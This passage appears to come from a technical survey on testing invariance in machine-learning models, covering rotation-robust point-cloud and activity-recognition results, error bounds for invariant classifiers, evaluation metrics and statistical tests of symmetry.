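*Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) proposes an adaptive form of canonicalisation, which means turning each object to a standard orientation before classifying it, and gives more recent results for ModelNet40 in the z/SO(3) setting. Each column below shows the percentage accuracy of methods built on the same basic network.

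| Method | PointNet | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 19.6 | 33.8 |
| Vector neurons | 77.5 | 89.5 |
| Canonicalisation | 79.6 | 88.8 |
| Adaptive canonicalisation | 81.4 | 91.8 |

The highest score, 91.8%, is close to RotationNet's 92.4% on upright objects in the 2017 comparison. A model can therefore perform well under arbitrary rotations with little loss of accuracy on this dataset. But the comparison with DGCNN covers only z/SO(3), so it doesn't show how much training on all rotations would narrow DGCNN's gap.

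Comparisons between papers need some caution. PointNet scores 14.7% in the 2017 table and 19.6% in the 2025 one, under nominally the same setting. The two vector-neuron scores in the 2025 table exactly match those in the 2022 table, which suggests that they were copied rather than obtained by retraining the networks. *Vector Neurons* lists the original spherical network at 76.7% in z/SO(3), whereas Esteves and colleagues reported 78.6%.

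Papers also differ in how they rotate training shapes. *Adaptive Canonicalization* applies new vertical-axis rotations throughout training. *LexiCan* (2026) uses the label z/SO(3) for training on upright shapes with no rotation, and in its other settings it gives each shape one fixed random rotation. An ordinary network then sees each training shape in only one orientation, so it probably learns less about rotation than it would from a new rotation each time. This would make built-in invariance look more valuable. Evaluators should therefore state how often the rotations change, as well as which group they come from.

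*Hierarchical Direction Perception via Atomic Dot-Product Operators for Rotation-Invariant Point Clouds Learning* (2025) applies the three standard settings to ModelNet40 and to ScanObjectNN, a dataset of scanned real objects. None of these settings trains on all rotations and tests on upright objects, a combination that would show how much augmentation lowers accuracy on ordinary data. The clean scores missing from Baek and colleagues' paper would have shown the same for activity recognition.

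## When a perturbation changes the right answer

A matched test keeps each window's original label, so it assumes that the perturbation does not change the correct answer. This is safe for walking, because a person whose phone turns round in a pocket is still walking. It is doubtful for sitting, standing and lying down, because the main evidence for these is the direction of gravity, which an unrestricted rotation removes.

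### Scores for each activity

Maruyama gives CatEquiv's scores for each activity on the perturbed test set, from one training run. Precision is the share of the network's predictions of an activity that are correct, and recall is the share of that activity's windows that the network finds. F1 combines the two. The last column is recall multiplied by the number of test windows for that activity.

| Activity | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct windows |
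|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 481 of 496 |
| Walking upstairs | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 457 of 471 |
| Walking downstairs | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 367 of 420 |
| Sitting | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 163 of 491 |
| Standing | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 393 of 532 |
| Laying | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 278 of 537 |

The network is right on 94% of the moving windows but only 53% of the still ones, and 726 of its 808 errors are on still windows. Always answering "laying" would get 34% of the still windows right.

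Few of these errors confuse movement with rest. Dividing the number of correct windows for each activity by its precision gives the number of times the network predicted that activity. The totals are 1,387 for the moving activities and 1,560 for the still ones, which equal the true totals. The network got 1,305 moving windows right, so it labeled at most 82 moving windows as still. Because the totals match, it also labeled at most 82 still windows as moving. It therefore separates movement from rest in at least 94% of all windows, and its main weakness is telling one posture from another.

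Maruyama attributes this weakness to the loss of gravity's direction. As a simplified example, suppose a phone on a belt reads $(0, 9.8, 0)$ when the wearer stands and $(0, 0, 9.8)$ when the wearer lies down. A quarter turn about the first axis takes one reading to the other, so a rotation-invariant network has to give them the same label. Real windows also contain small movements such as swaying and breathing, which probably explain why CatEquiv does better than 34%.

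### The digits 6 and 9

A test that keeps the original label after a perturbation can go wrong in two ways. If the perturbation changes the true label, the test counts correct answers as errors. The perturbation may also remove useful evidence without changing the true label, which makes the test inputs harder to classify than real ones.

The digits 6 and 9 can illustrate either problem. In many printed fonts, a 6 turned upside down is a 9, so the right answer changes. Handwritten digits are less symmetrical, so an upside-down 6 often still differs a little from a 9, and one can reasonably still call it a 6. Its label stays the same, but a reader has lost the easiest way to recognise it.

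Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, trained a network on each kind of digit that was invariant to quarter turns and mirror reflections, and compared it with an ordinary convolutional network. Accuracy was as follows, in percent:

| Digits | Network | All digits | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed | Ordinary | 96.6 | 94.9 | 96.1 |
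| Printed | Invariant | 92.5 | 63.1 | 76.2 |
| Handwritten | Ordinary | 98.2 | 98.0 | 96.8 |
| Handwritten | Invariant | 96.2 | 93.7 | 95.3 |

Invariance reduced accuracy far more on printed digits than on handwritten ones, since a rotated printed 6 can be nearly identical to a 9. Among handwritten digits, the largest loss was on the digit 2, where accuracy fell from 98.6% to 91.8% because a vertical reflection makes a handwritten 2 look like a 5.

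When a posture window from a standing person is rotated, the altered readings could also come from either of two situations. The person may still be standing after the phone has slipped, or may have lain down with the phone in its usual place. The correct label is "standing" in the first case and "laying" in the second, and an evaluator can't tell from the readings alone which applies. Keeping the original label assumes that only the phone moved.

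### The error floor for an invariant classifier

An invariant classifier gives the same answer for every input in an orbit. If 60% of the data on an orbit have one label and 40% have another, the best it can do is predict the majority label, which is wrong 40% of the time. More data or a larger network cannot reduce this error.

Wang and colleagues turn this argument into a general bound. For a finite set of inputs, let $p(z)$ be the probability of input $z$ and $f(z)$ its true label. Then the error rate of any invariant classifier is at least

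$$\sum_{O}\; \min_{y} \sum_{\substack{z \in O \\ f(z) \neq y}} p(z),$$

where $O$ runs over the orbits and $y$ over the possible labels. The inner sum is the probability of the inputs that the answer $y$ would get wrong, and the minimum picks the best answer for that orbit. With continuous data, integrals replace the sums.

One of their examples has four inputs in two orbits. The inputs in one orbit have probabilities 0.3 and 0.4 and different labels. An invariant classifier must give both the same label, so it does best by misclassifying the less likely one. The inputs in the other orbit share a label and add no error, so the lower bound on error is 0.3. The bound is tight because a classifier that gives every orbit its majority label achieves it.

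A similar floor applies when the output is a number. If standing means a torso angle of 0 degrees and lying means 90, and the two are equally common on an orbit, an invariant model minimises its squared error by answering 45 degrees every time. The floor is the variance of the true values on the orbit, here $45^2 = 2{,}025$.

Wang and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated robot arm. In a stacking task, a mirrored scene requires a mirrored action. In a sorting task, the robot has to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, even if the scene is mirrored. A network with mirror equivariance must also mirror its action when the scene is mirrored, so it can succeed in at most half of the sorting episodes. If stacking makes up a share $c$ of the episodes, the network's overall success rate can be at most $0.5 + 0.5c$. Its measured rates closely followed this limit, while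 those of an ordinary network stayed roughly constant.

The bound depends on knowing which inputs share an orbit. For printed digits, Wang and colleagues assumed that every 6 shares an orbit with a 9. These digits make up a fifth of the data, so the lowest possible error should be half of that, or 10%, but the invariant network's error was 7.5%. They attribute this to fonts in which a rotated 9 differs slightly from a 6, so those digits do not share an orbit.

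In activity recognition, a Haar-uniform rotation makes every position on an orbit equally likely, whatever the activity. A window's position on its orbit then carries no information about the label, so even a classifier without any invariance can't beat the floor on the rotated test. On unrotated data, the floor applies only to invariant classifiers. A test that uses only rotated data therefore hides the accuracy lost to invariance, because the rotation has removed the same information from every model's input. CatEquiv's posture scores may be poor partly because the network discards this information, though it also discards some that a rotation would leave intact, such as handedness.

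### Transformed inputs that never occur

The bound covers only conflicts between inputs that both occur in the data. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) introduced a classification of model symmetries that also covers transformed inputs that never occur. Wang and colleagues apply it to each pair of an input $x$ and a transformation $g$. For an invariant model, the three types are:

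- Correct: $gx$ can occur in the data, and its true label is the same as that of $x$.
- Incorrect: $gx$ can occur in the data, but its true label is different.
- Extrinsic: $gx$ never occurs in the data.

After a half turn, the digit 0 is still a 0 (correct), a 6 becomes a 9 (incorrect) and a 4 is no longer a digit (extrinsic). All three types can also be made from one window of readings from a belt-worn phone, recorded while the wearer is standing. Rotating the readings about the vertical axis gives readings that another standing person could produce (correct). A quarter turn that points gravity in the direction it has when the wearer is lying down gives readings that belong to lying down (incorrect). A half turn that puts the phone upside down gives readings that nobody produced, if everyone wore the phone the same way up (extrinsic).

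The 2022 paper found that extrinsic symmetry can help a model learn. Wang and colleagues show that it can also do harm, even though it does not raise the error floor. In another version of the robot's sorting task, the left and right sides of the workspace had different sets of grey shades, so a mirrored scene could never occur. The ordinary network succeeded in 99.5% of episodes because it could use position directly. The mirror-equivariant network lost that evidence, even though mirroring changed no labels. It had to learn which shades belonged to which side, and succeeded in only 71.5% of episodes.

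*Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) found that a network built around the wrong symmetry group did worse than one with no built-in symmetry. Random labelling mistakes were much less of a problem for networks with the right group. With 30% of the training labels corrupted, symmetry still substituted for training data at 97% of the rate measured with clean labels. A few mislabelled windows are therefore weaker evidence against an invariance than labels that conflict systematically within its orbits.

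*On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) uses the same three types to study calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Calibration matters on a mixed orbit because the model can't avoid errors there, but its confidence can still reflect how often they occur. On the 60–40 orbit, a model that gives the majority label with 60% confidence is well calibrated, and a program using its output could request more evidence.

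### Measuring preferred orientations

Orientation can be useful evidence only if the data favour some orientations over others. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, propose a way to check this without any labels:

1. Split the training inputs at random into two halves, and do the same for the test inputs.
2. Apply a random transformation from the group to every input in one half, and leave the other half unchanged.
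3. Train a small network to tell transformed inputs from unchanged ones.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test inputs.

If the data have no preferred orientation, the two halves look alike and accuracy should be about 50%. If every object has a recognisable standard orientation, accuracy can approach 100%. For a finite group the maximum is lower, because a random transformation sometimes leaves the input unchanged. With four quarter turns this happens a quarter of the time, which gives a maximum of 87.5%.

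The network reached 93.9% on ModelNet40, the collection of computer-designed objects, and 98.3% on QM9, a dataset of about 133,000 small molecules. It reached 86.9% on handwritten digits with quarter turns, close to the maximum. All three datasets therefore have strong preferred orientations. QM9's probably come from the software that generated the molecules' shapes, since the properties to be predicted do not depend on a molecule's orientation.

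Lawrence and colleagues then compared an ordinary network with invariant alternatives. Their comparison included training on all rotations and testing on unrotated objects, the combination missing from the usual point-cloud settings. The last column below gives the average error, in debye, in predicting the strength of a molecule's dipole (the separation of its electric charge), so lower is better in that column.

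| Network and training | Test data | ModelNet40 accuracy | QM9 dipole error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no rotations | Unrotated | 78.1% | 0.275 |
| Ordinary, trained on rotations | Unrotated | 62.0% | 0.245 |
| Ordinary, averaged over random rotations | Unrotated | 61.9% | 0.217 |
| Equivariant | Unrotated | 60.1% | 0.131 |
| Ordinary, no rotations | Rotated | 16.9% | 0.471 |
| Ordinary, trained on rotations | Rotated | 62.4% | 0.243 |

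On ModelNet40, all three ways of obtaining invariance lower accuracy on unrotated objects by 16 to 18 points. Architecture can't fully explain the drop, because two of the three use the ordinary network. The equivariant network should keep its 60% accuracy under rotation, which would put it 43 points ahead of the ordinary network trained without rotations. An evaluator who ran only the matched test would therefore choose the equivariant network, even though it is 18 points less accurate than the ordinary one on the original, unrotated objects.

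Invariance helped on QM9 even though its molecules are more strongly aligned than the objects in ModelNet40. On unrotated molecules, the equivariant network's dipole error was less than half the ordinary network's. For nearly all the other properties, training on rotations either helped or did no significant harm. A preferred orientation alone is therefore not enough to make invariance harmful.

The difference seems to depend on whether orientation predicts the label. To test this, Lawrence and colleagues used a small, untrained equivariant network to assign an orientation to each object, then trained another network to predict the label from that orientation alone. On ModelNet40, the second network was 12.5% accurate, compared with 8.9% after random rotation. For three properties in QM9, orientation reduced the prediction error by only 2% to 5%. When they aligned the molecules of a smaller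 dataset by dipole direction, the error in predicting the dipole fell by about two-thirds, and an ordinary network then outperformed an equivariant one.

They also suggest that invariance helps on QM9 because small groups of atoms appear in many orientations even when whole molecules do not. The detection network's accuracy fell from 98.3% on whole molecules to 65.9% on such groups. But this explanation can't fully account for the contrast between the datasets, because small patches of ModelNet40 objects have little preferred orientation either, with detection accuracy of only 55.6% on patches of 10 points.

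Their analysis of linear regression shows how augmentation can hurt even when the true answer is exactly invariant. Suppose the answer depends on an invariant feature, and a feature that changes under rotation happens to be strongly correlated with it. The correlated feature is useful for prediction, but augmentation makes it unusable. Whether this matters depends on how many features there are. With $n$ examples, $d$ features and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected error of ordinary regression is

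$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}$$

when $d < n-1$. Full augmentation replaces $d$ with $d_0$, the number of independent invariant features. With 101 examples, 50 features and 20 invariant ones, the error falls from $\sigma^2$ to $0.25\sigma^2$. Augmentation always helps in this regime. When there are more features than examples, strong correlations can make it harmful.

The detection test can miss a preferred orientation. In one artificial dataset, each point's class completely determined its height, but the network scored only about 50% at telling shifted points from unshifted ones. To detect the shift, it would first have had to solve the difficult problem of classifying the points. A high score is therefore good evidence of a preferred orientation, but a low score is weaker evidence that there is none.

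The same method would suit UCI-HAR, with random rotations applied to whole windows. The detection score would almost certainly be high, because the volunteers wore the phone on a belt. It would be more informative to predict the activity from the average direction of gravity alone. If this worked well for the three postures but poorly for the three kinds of walking, it would show that rotation removes evidence mainly for the postures.

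### Excessive invariance

A model is too sensitive if perturbing an input changes its output but not the right answer, and too invariant if the perturbation changes the right answer but not the model's output. Matched tests check only for excessive sensitivity.

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed that image classifiers can ignore changes that alter the right answer. They built a network whose input can be recovered exactly from its internal values, which include scores for the 1,000 ImageNet categories. They combined one image's category scores with another image's remaining values and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. They found the same weakness in a standard network by searching for such images directly.

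In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) reported that training classifiers to resist small changes can make them more vulnerable than ordinary classifiers to small changes that alter the true label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) traced the problem to a common assumption in robustness tests that any change below a fixed size preserves the true label, when altering just 20 pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5.

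One study tested a digit classifier that was mathematically proven to keep its correct prediction on 87% of test images when each pixel's brightness changed by up to 0.4. The researchers altered 100 images within this limit, aiming to change which digit people saw. When they altered the images by hand, people gave 88% of them a new label, and the classifier's predictions matched people's labels on only 12%. With an automated method, the match was 60%. The guarantee was sound, but it covered changes that turned one digit into another, which made the original prediction wrong.

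Evaluators cannot, in general, avoid changing the right answer just by choosing a better measure of perturbation size. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always places inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels is as hard as the classification task itself. Evaluators therefore have to use knowledge of the particular task to decide which changes preserve the label.

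### Testing for changes that should matter

A sensitivity test checks whether a model's output changes when the correct answer changes. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) paired such tests with invariance tests in CheckList, a method for testing language models. In an invariance test, the evaluator makes a label-preserving change and expects the same prediction. In a directional expectation test, the evaluator makes a change with a known effect on the answer. For example, adding "You are lame." to a message to an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Neither kind needs labelled data, because the evaluator compares two predictions.

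Two of their tests replace a person's name in a task where the model decides whether two questions ask the same thing. Replacing the name in both questions should leave the answer unchanged, while replacing it in only one should make the questions different. The language model BERT failed 11.8% of the cases where the name changed in both questions and 35.1% of those where it changed in one. For RoBERTa, a related model, the rates were 9.4% and 30.1%. Both models scored about 91% on the ordinary test set. A model that ignored names would pass every case where the name changed in both questions, so those cases alone would make it look better than BERT or RoBERTa.

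To test sensitivity to posture, an evaluator can pair real recordings of a standing window and a lying window from the same volunteer, with the phone in the same place, and apply the same random rotation to both. A model passes a pair only if it labels both windows correctly. A model that always answers "standing" passes no pairs, and one that guesses at random among the six activities passes about 3%. CatEquiv correctly labels 74% of standing windows and 52% of lying ones, so it would pass about 38% of pairs if its errors were independent.

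Rotating a standing window until gravity points in the lying direction does not change the correct answer in the matched test, which is still "standing". An artificial pair that used the same rotation but labeled the result "laying" would contradict that test, and a model that receives only this window could not pass both.

Supplying a second window resolves the conflict, just as the second question does in CheckList. A reference window from when the same person was walking shows which way gravity points when the wearer is upright. Walking is a practical choice because CatEquiv recognises it reliably even after rotation. The evaluator can then run three tests on each standing window:

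1. Rotate the reference and the standing window together, by the same random rotation. The phone sits differently on the body, so the answer should stay "standing".
2. Rotate only the standing window, by 75 to 90 degrees about a horizontal axis. The body has tipped over, so the model's score for "standing" should fall.
3. Rotate only the standing window, by the same angle about the vertical axis. The person has turned to face another way, so the answer should stay "standing".

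The rotation applies to both the accelerometer and the gyroscope. Test 2 leaves out smaller angles because a person who leans by 40 degrees could be standing, sitting or getting up, so the evaluator doesn't know the right answer. The test requires only a lower score because a rotated standing window still contains the sway of a standing person and is not a realistic recording of someone lying down.

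A model can pass all three tests by using the angle between the two directions of gravity. If the reference window reads $(0, 9.8, 0)$ and the current window reads $(0, 0, 9.8)$, the angle is 90 degrees, and rotating both readings together doesn't change it. A model that is invariant to separate rotations of the two windows would pass tests 1 and 3 whenever it recognised the original window, but would always fail test 2.

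Sitting needs its own pairs of real windows because a phone at the waist may tilt only slightly when the wearer sits down. A model could therefore detect lying perfectly and still confuse sitting with standing. CatEquiv's F1 for sitting is 0.36, the lowest of the six activities, which is a good reason to report results for sitting and standing pairs separately.

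## What the scores measure and what is guaranteed in advance

Posture pairs test whether a model keeps the information it needs. A short proof gives the result of the matched test in advance when the model discards the tested information by design.

### Why an invariant model scores the same on both test sets

Suppose a model computes a representation $I(x)$ of a window and then applies a classifier $h$ to it. Let $\ell$ be a loss, a number that says how bad the output is when the right answer is $y$. If $I(gx) = I(x)$ for every $g$ in the group, then

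$$\ell\big(h(I(gx)),\, y\big) = \ell\big(h(I(x)),\, y\big)$$

for every window. Averaging both sides over the windows and over the random draws of $g$ shows that the expected loss is the same on perturbed and clean data. Maruyama gives this proof in the feature study. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the result is a statement about accuracy.

The proof holds for any classifier, trained or not, and for any way of drawing $g$. Since the equality holds for each window separately, it holds exactly on any finite test set, as long as the evaluator keeps the original labels.

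Running the test on a model designed to be invariant is a useful check on the implementation, as it was for the spherical network of Esteves and colleagues, but it can't reveal any robustness in that model beyond what has already been proved. The score also shows how accurate the model is after discarding the nuisance factor, although the clean test would give the same number. Most of the new information is about the rival models, whose drops in accuracy show how much they rely on the nuisance factor.

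The proof doesn't quite cover Maruyama's full feature set, because of its two amplitudes. A model like this needs a weaker guarantee.

### A limit for models that are not invariant

Let $\psi(x)$ be any representation, and let $\|\psi(gx) - \psi(x)\|$ be the distance that a perturbation moves it. A function is $L$-Lipschitz if its output never moves more than $L$ times as far as its input. If the classifier is $L$-Lipschitz and the loss is $L_\ell$-Lipschitz in the classifier's output, then moving the features by a distance $d$ changes the class scores by at most $Ld$ and the loss by at most $L_\ell L d$. Averaging gives Maruyama's bound:

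$$\big|\,\text{perturbed loss} - \text{clean loss}\,\big| \;\le\; L_\ell\, L\; \mathbb{E}\,\|\psi(gx) - \psi(x)\|.$$

For example, a quarter turn changes the reading $(3, 4, 12)$ to $(-4, 3, 12)$. If the features are the three coordinates, they move by $\sqrt{49 + 1} \approx 7.07$. If the only feature is the length, it doesn't move, and the bound is zero.

The bound is only an upper limit. A classifier that uses only the third coordinate gives the same output for both readings, even though the features move by 7.07. Maruyama's introduction overstates the theorem by saying that non-equivariant models degrade "in proportion to" how far their features move, because the theorem shows only that they degrade by no more than that. Maruyama also doesn't report how far the features move for any of the four feature sets, so a reader can't compare the bound with the measured losses.

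The bound also doesn't apply to accuracy, since a tiny change in the scores can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Limiting the loss of accuracy requires the margin, which is the top class score minus the runner-up. If the vector of class scores moves by at most $Ld$, the difference between any two scores changes by at most $\sqrt{2}\,Ld$, so a prediction with a larger margin can't change. With $L = 0.1$ and $d = 7.07$, this holds for any margin above 1. An evaluator can count the windows with margins too small to rule out a change, and accuracy can't fall by more than their share of all windows.

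### When the less robust model is the better choice

Suppose a designer has to choose between two models. One scores 0.645 on both clean and perturbed data. The other scores 0.95 on clean data and 0.19 on perturbed data. The perturbed scores are rounded from Maruyama's results for the full and raw feature sets, respectively, but the clean scores are assumptions.

If a share $p$ of real inputs is perturbed in the way the test perturbs them, the second model's overall accuracy is $0.95(1-p) + 0.19p$. The two models tie when

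$$p = \frac{0.95 - 0.645}{0.95 - 0.19} \approx 0.40.$$

So the invariant model is the better choice only if more than about 40% of real inputs are perturbed. The matched test alone would make it look better by 45 points in every case. The 40% threshold also depends heavily on the second model's missing clean score. The two models would tie at 31% if that score were 0.85, and at 19% if it were 0.75.

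The same calculation works for the ModelNet40 results of Lawrence and colleagues, which include a measured clean score for the ordinary network. That network scores 78.1% on unrotated objects and 16.9% on rotated ones. The equivariant network scores 60.1%, and if rotation doesn't change that score, the two tie when 30% of objects arrive in a random orientation. The version trained on rotations scores about 62% on both kinds of object, so it ties with the ordinary network when 26% of objects are rotated and stays slightly ahead of the equivariant one whatever the percentage.

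This calculation assumes that real perturbations are as severe as those in the test. If phones mostly tilt by 20 degrees, the less robust model may lose little accuracy and could still be the more accurate one even when every input is perturbed. An average over inputs can also hide how errors are distributed across users. If 40% of users carry their phones in unfamiliar orientations all day, the second model works well for most users and is useless to the rest, while the first is mediocre for everyone. A designer of a fall alarm would probably prefer one of these models to the other, even though their average accuracy is the same.

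### Scores that rank models differently

Apart from clean and perturbed accuracy, evaluators often report the accuracy gap (the difference between the two), consistency, or worst-case accuracy, which is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly in every version on the orbit. A made-up test with four windows, one of them labelled "laying", shows how much the choice matters. Each window has four versions, the original and three altered ones. For consistency, the evaluator draws two of the four versions at random, with replacement.

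| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy over all versions | Worst-case accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right on every version of three windows, always gives the same wrong answer for the fourth | 75% | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| B: wrong on one altered version of each window | 100% | 75% | 0% | 62.5% |
| C: always answers "laying" | 25% | 25% | 25% | 100% |

Models A and C both have perfect consistency and no accuracy gap, so neither score distinguishes a good invariant model from one that ignores its input. The accuracy gap also penalizes model B for being right on all the original windows, although B is at least as accurate as A on both kinds of data. Worst-case accuracy shows that C is a poor model, but it gives B zero because B has a single weak spot in each orbit. That score is appropriate if someone can choose the perturbation to cause an error, but too harsh if perturbations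 arise by chance.

For an exactly invariant model, clean, perturbed and worst-case accuracy are all equal. For other models, worst-case accuracy is hard to measure when the group is infinite. The worst-shift scores for image models used a finite set of shifts, so the evaluators could try them all. There are infinitely many rotations, so an evaluator has to sample them. If 1% of rotations cause an error on a given window, 10 random rotations have a 10% chance of including one, and 100 have a 63% chance. Measured worst-case accuracy therefore falls as the evaluator samples more rotations, and two scores are comparable only if they are based on the same number of samples.

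The remaining option is to compare representations instead of predictions, as Speicher and colleagues did with their ratio of distances. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) used nearest neighbours in *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*. They pooled several altered copies of every test image with a given label. For each copy, they found the copies with the most similar network outputs and counted how many came from the same original image. With five versions of each image, the score is usually between 20% and 100%.

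They compared this invariance score with worst-case accuracy on handwritten digits, which were altered either by removing fine texture or by rotating them up to 60 degrees. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Texture, worst-case accuracy | Texture, invariance | Rotation, worst-case accuracy | Rotation, invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 98.3 | 92.4 | 28.9 | 20.6 |
| Augmentation | 99.0 | 99.2 | 93.6 | 58.3 |
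| Augmentation and a penalty on squared distance | 99.0 | 100 | 95.1 | 65.4 |
| Augmentation and a discriminator | 98.8 | 35.0 | 93.2 | 39.3 |

The penalty in the third row discourages the network from giving different outputs for an image and its altered copy. The discriminator in the fourth row is a second network that learns to tell altered images from originals, and the classifier is trained to prevent this. For 98.8% of digits, the classifier trained with the discriminator was right on every tested texture, but its invariance score was only 35.0%.

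The likely reason is that the score is relative. A good classifier may map every 3 to nearly the same output, so the outputs for copies of one particular 3 are hardly closer to each other than to those for other 3s. The score would then be low even though the copies' outputs barely differ. Distances between images with the same label can therefore be a poor baseline for judging distances between a classifier's representations.

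### Telling discarded information from rearranged information

When a perturbation changes a layer's values, the layer may have lost the information about where things were, or it may hold the same information in a different arrangement. Most of the scores above can't separate these cases. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, propose a pair of scores for this purpose, the subspace-based equivariance and invariance scores. They calculate them for one layer at a time, without labels and without telling the method which transformation they applied:

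1. Run a batch of images and their transformed versions through the network, and record the layer's values for both.
2. Arrange each set of values in a table with one row for each position in the image and one column for each combination of image and channel (a channel is the output of one filter).
3. Reduce each table to the main patterns across positions, enough to account for 99% of the variation.
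4. Find pairs of weighted combinations of these patterns, one for the original and one for the transformed images, whose values are as strongly correlated as possible. This is canonical correlation analysis.

Let $\rho_i$ be the correlation of the $i$-th pair, and $w_i$ and $v_i$ its two lists of weights. With $r$ pairs, the scores are

$$S_{\text{equiv}} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} |\rho_i|, \qquad S_{\text{inv}} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} \rho_i\,|\cos(w_i, v_i)|.$$

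The equivariance score is high if a linear formula can recover the original pattern from the transformed one. The invariance score is high only if the same weights also work for both patterns. To check the scores on known cases, Lin and colleagues transformed a layer's values directly. Both scores were near 1 when the values stayed the same and near 0 for random values. For shifts, rotations and changes in size, the equivariance score stayed above 0.85 while the invariance score dropped sharply.

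They then trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, and tested it with mild rotations, shifts and changes of size. Augmentation with the same kinds of change raised both scores in the deepest layer, invariance from about 0.28 to 0.41 and equivariance from about 0.45 to 0.62, although one might have expected it to make the network lose information about position. In a vision transformer, the invariance score stayed between 0.03 and 0.06 at every depth.

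A low invariance score in an inner layer doesn't mean that the predictions are unstable, since later layers can still remove the difference. The scores also cover only linear relationships. In the formula as printed, $w_i$ and $v_i$ refer to different patterns, because step 3 chooses the patterns separately for the two tables. If a transformation moved every image's values to new positions in the same way, the patterns would move with them, and the weights could match perfectly despite the change. An evaluator should convert both lists to weights on the original positions before comparing them.

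### What the error bars cover

Maruyama ran the feature study's perturbed test five times, with new random perturbations each time. The full feature set had an average accuracy of 0.6415 with a standard deviation of 0.0041, and the raw features had 0.1773 with 0.0086. All five runs used the same trained classifiers and test windows, so the standard deviations measure only the variation from the random perturbations. They do not measure how the scores would change with new people or retrained models.

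An exactly invariant model would have a deviation of zero, because no draw could change any of its predictions. The deviation of 0.0041 is a sign that the two amplitudes affected the full set's predictions. It corresponds to about 12 of the 2,947 windows, but more windows than that must have changed, because changes from right to wrong partly cancel changes from wrong to right. If $q_i$ is the chance that the model classifies window $i$ correctly after a random perturbation, and the draws for different windows are independent, the variance of the accuracy is the average of $q_i(1-q_i)$ divided by the number of windows. The average of $q_i(1-q_i)$ is therefore $2{,}947 \times 0.0041^2 \approx 0.05$. The chance that a window is right in one run and wrong in another is twice that, about 10%. Five runs give only a very rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the true figure could be several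 times smaller or larger.

For a claim about new wearers, the number of people matters more than the number of windows. The test windows come from nine volunteers, and windows from one person resemble each other. If accuracy varied between people with a standard deviation of, say, 8 points, the standard error of the average over nine people would be $8/\sqrt{9} \approx 2.7$ points. That is more than six times the reported 0.41 points.

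An evaluator can estimate this uncertainty by resampling people, a method known as the cluster bootstrap:

1. Test both models on the same perturbed windows, using several draws of the perturbations, and record each volunteer's results separately.
2. Draw nine volunteers at random from the nine, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Compute each model's accuracy on all the windows of the drawn volunteers, counting repeated volunteers repeatedly, and take the difference between the models.
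4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Step 3 must score both models on the same drawn volunteers, so that the difficulty of classifying some people's movements, which affects any model, cancels in the difference. With only nine people, the resulting range tends to be too narrow. An interval based on the $t$ distribution is safer because it allows for small samples. For nine people, it extends 2.31 standard errors either way.

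This precaution would not change the main finding, because variation between nine people could not plausibly produce a 46-point lead over the raw features. The full set's 5.1-point lead over orientation pooling is less certain. If that lead varied between people with a standard deviation of 6 points, its standard error would be 2 points, and the interval would run from about 0.5 to 9.7.

Resampling the test volunteers leaves the trained models fixed, so it doesn't show how much the scores depend on training. To measure that, an evaluator would have to choose new training volunteers, retrain and test again, for example by leaving out a different group of the thirty volunteers each time. The networks would also have to be trained with several random seeds, though the feature study's linear classifier would not, because its training has a single best solution.

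If each person's difference were equally likely to favour either of two models, the chance that a particular model would lead for all nine people would be $1/2^9$, or 1 in 512.

### Testing a distribution for invariance

That calculation is a simple test of invariance. It tests the hypothesis that the distribution of the nine differences stays the same when any of them changes sign. Sign changes form a group, and statisticians have similar tests for other groups. Unlike a matched test, which checks a model, these tests check the distribution of data.

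Chiu, Sharp and Bloem-Reddy (2024), in *Randomization Tests for Conditional Group Symmetry*, describe the basic method. For phones on a belt, it could test whether gravity points in every direction equally often:

1. Choose a number that measures how uneven the data are. Here, take one gravity direction from each of the thirty volunteers, as an arrow of length 1, and compute the length of the average arrow.
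2. Apply a separate Haar-uniform rotation to each arrow and compute the number again.
3. Repeat step 2 a total of $B$ times.
4. If $k$ of the $B$ results are at least as large as the original, the p-value is $(1 + k)/(1 + B)$.

If thirty arrows have no preferred direction, their average typically has a length of about 0.18. Arrows from belt-worn phones would probably have an average length near 1. If none of 100 randomised results reached the observed length, the p-value would be 1/101. The method assumes independent data points, which is why each person contributes only one arrow.

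Such a test is impossible for gains, because no distribution of nonzero readings can be invariant under every gain. Readings with lengths from 1 to 2, from 2 to 4, from 4 to 8 and so on would have to be equally common, and infinitely many equal shares can't add up to 100%. Chiu and colleagues explain that a distribution can be invariant in this way only for compact groups, which include the rotations and circular shifts. A model's output can still be invariant under all gains, but an evaluator has to choose a range from which to draw the test gains.

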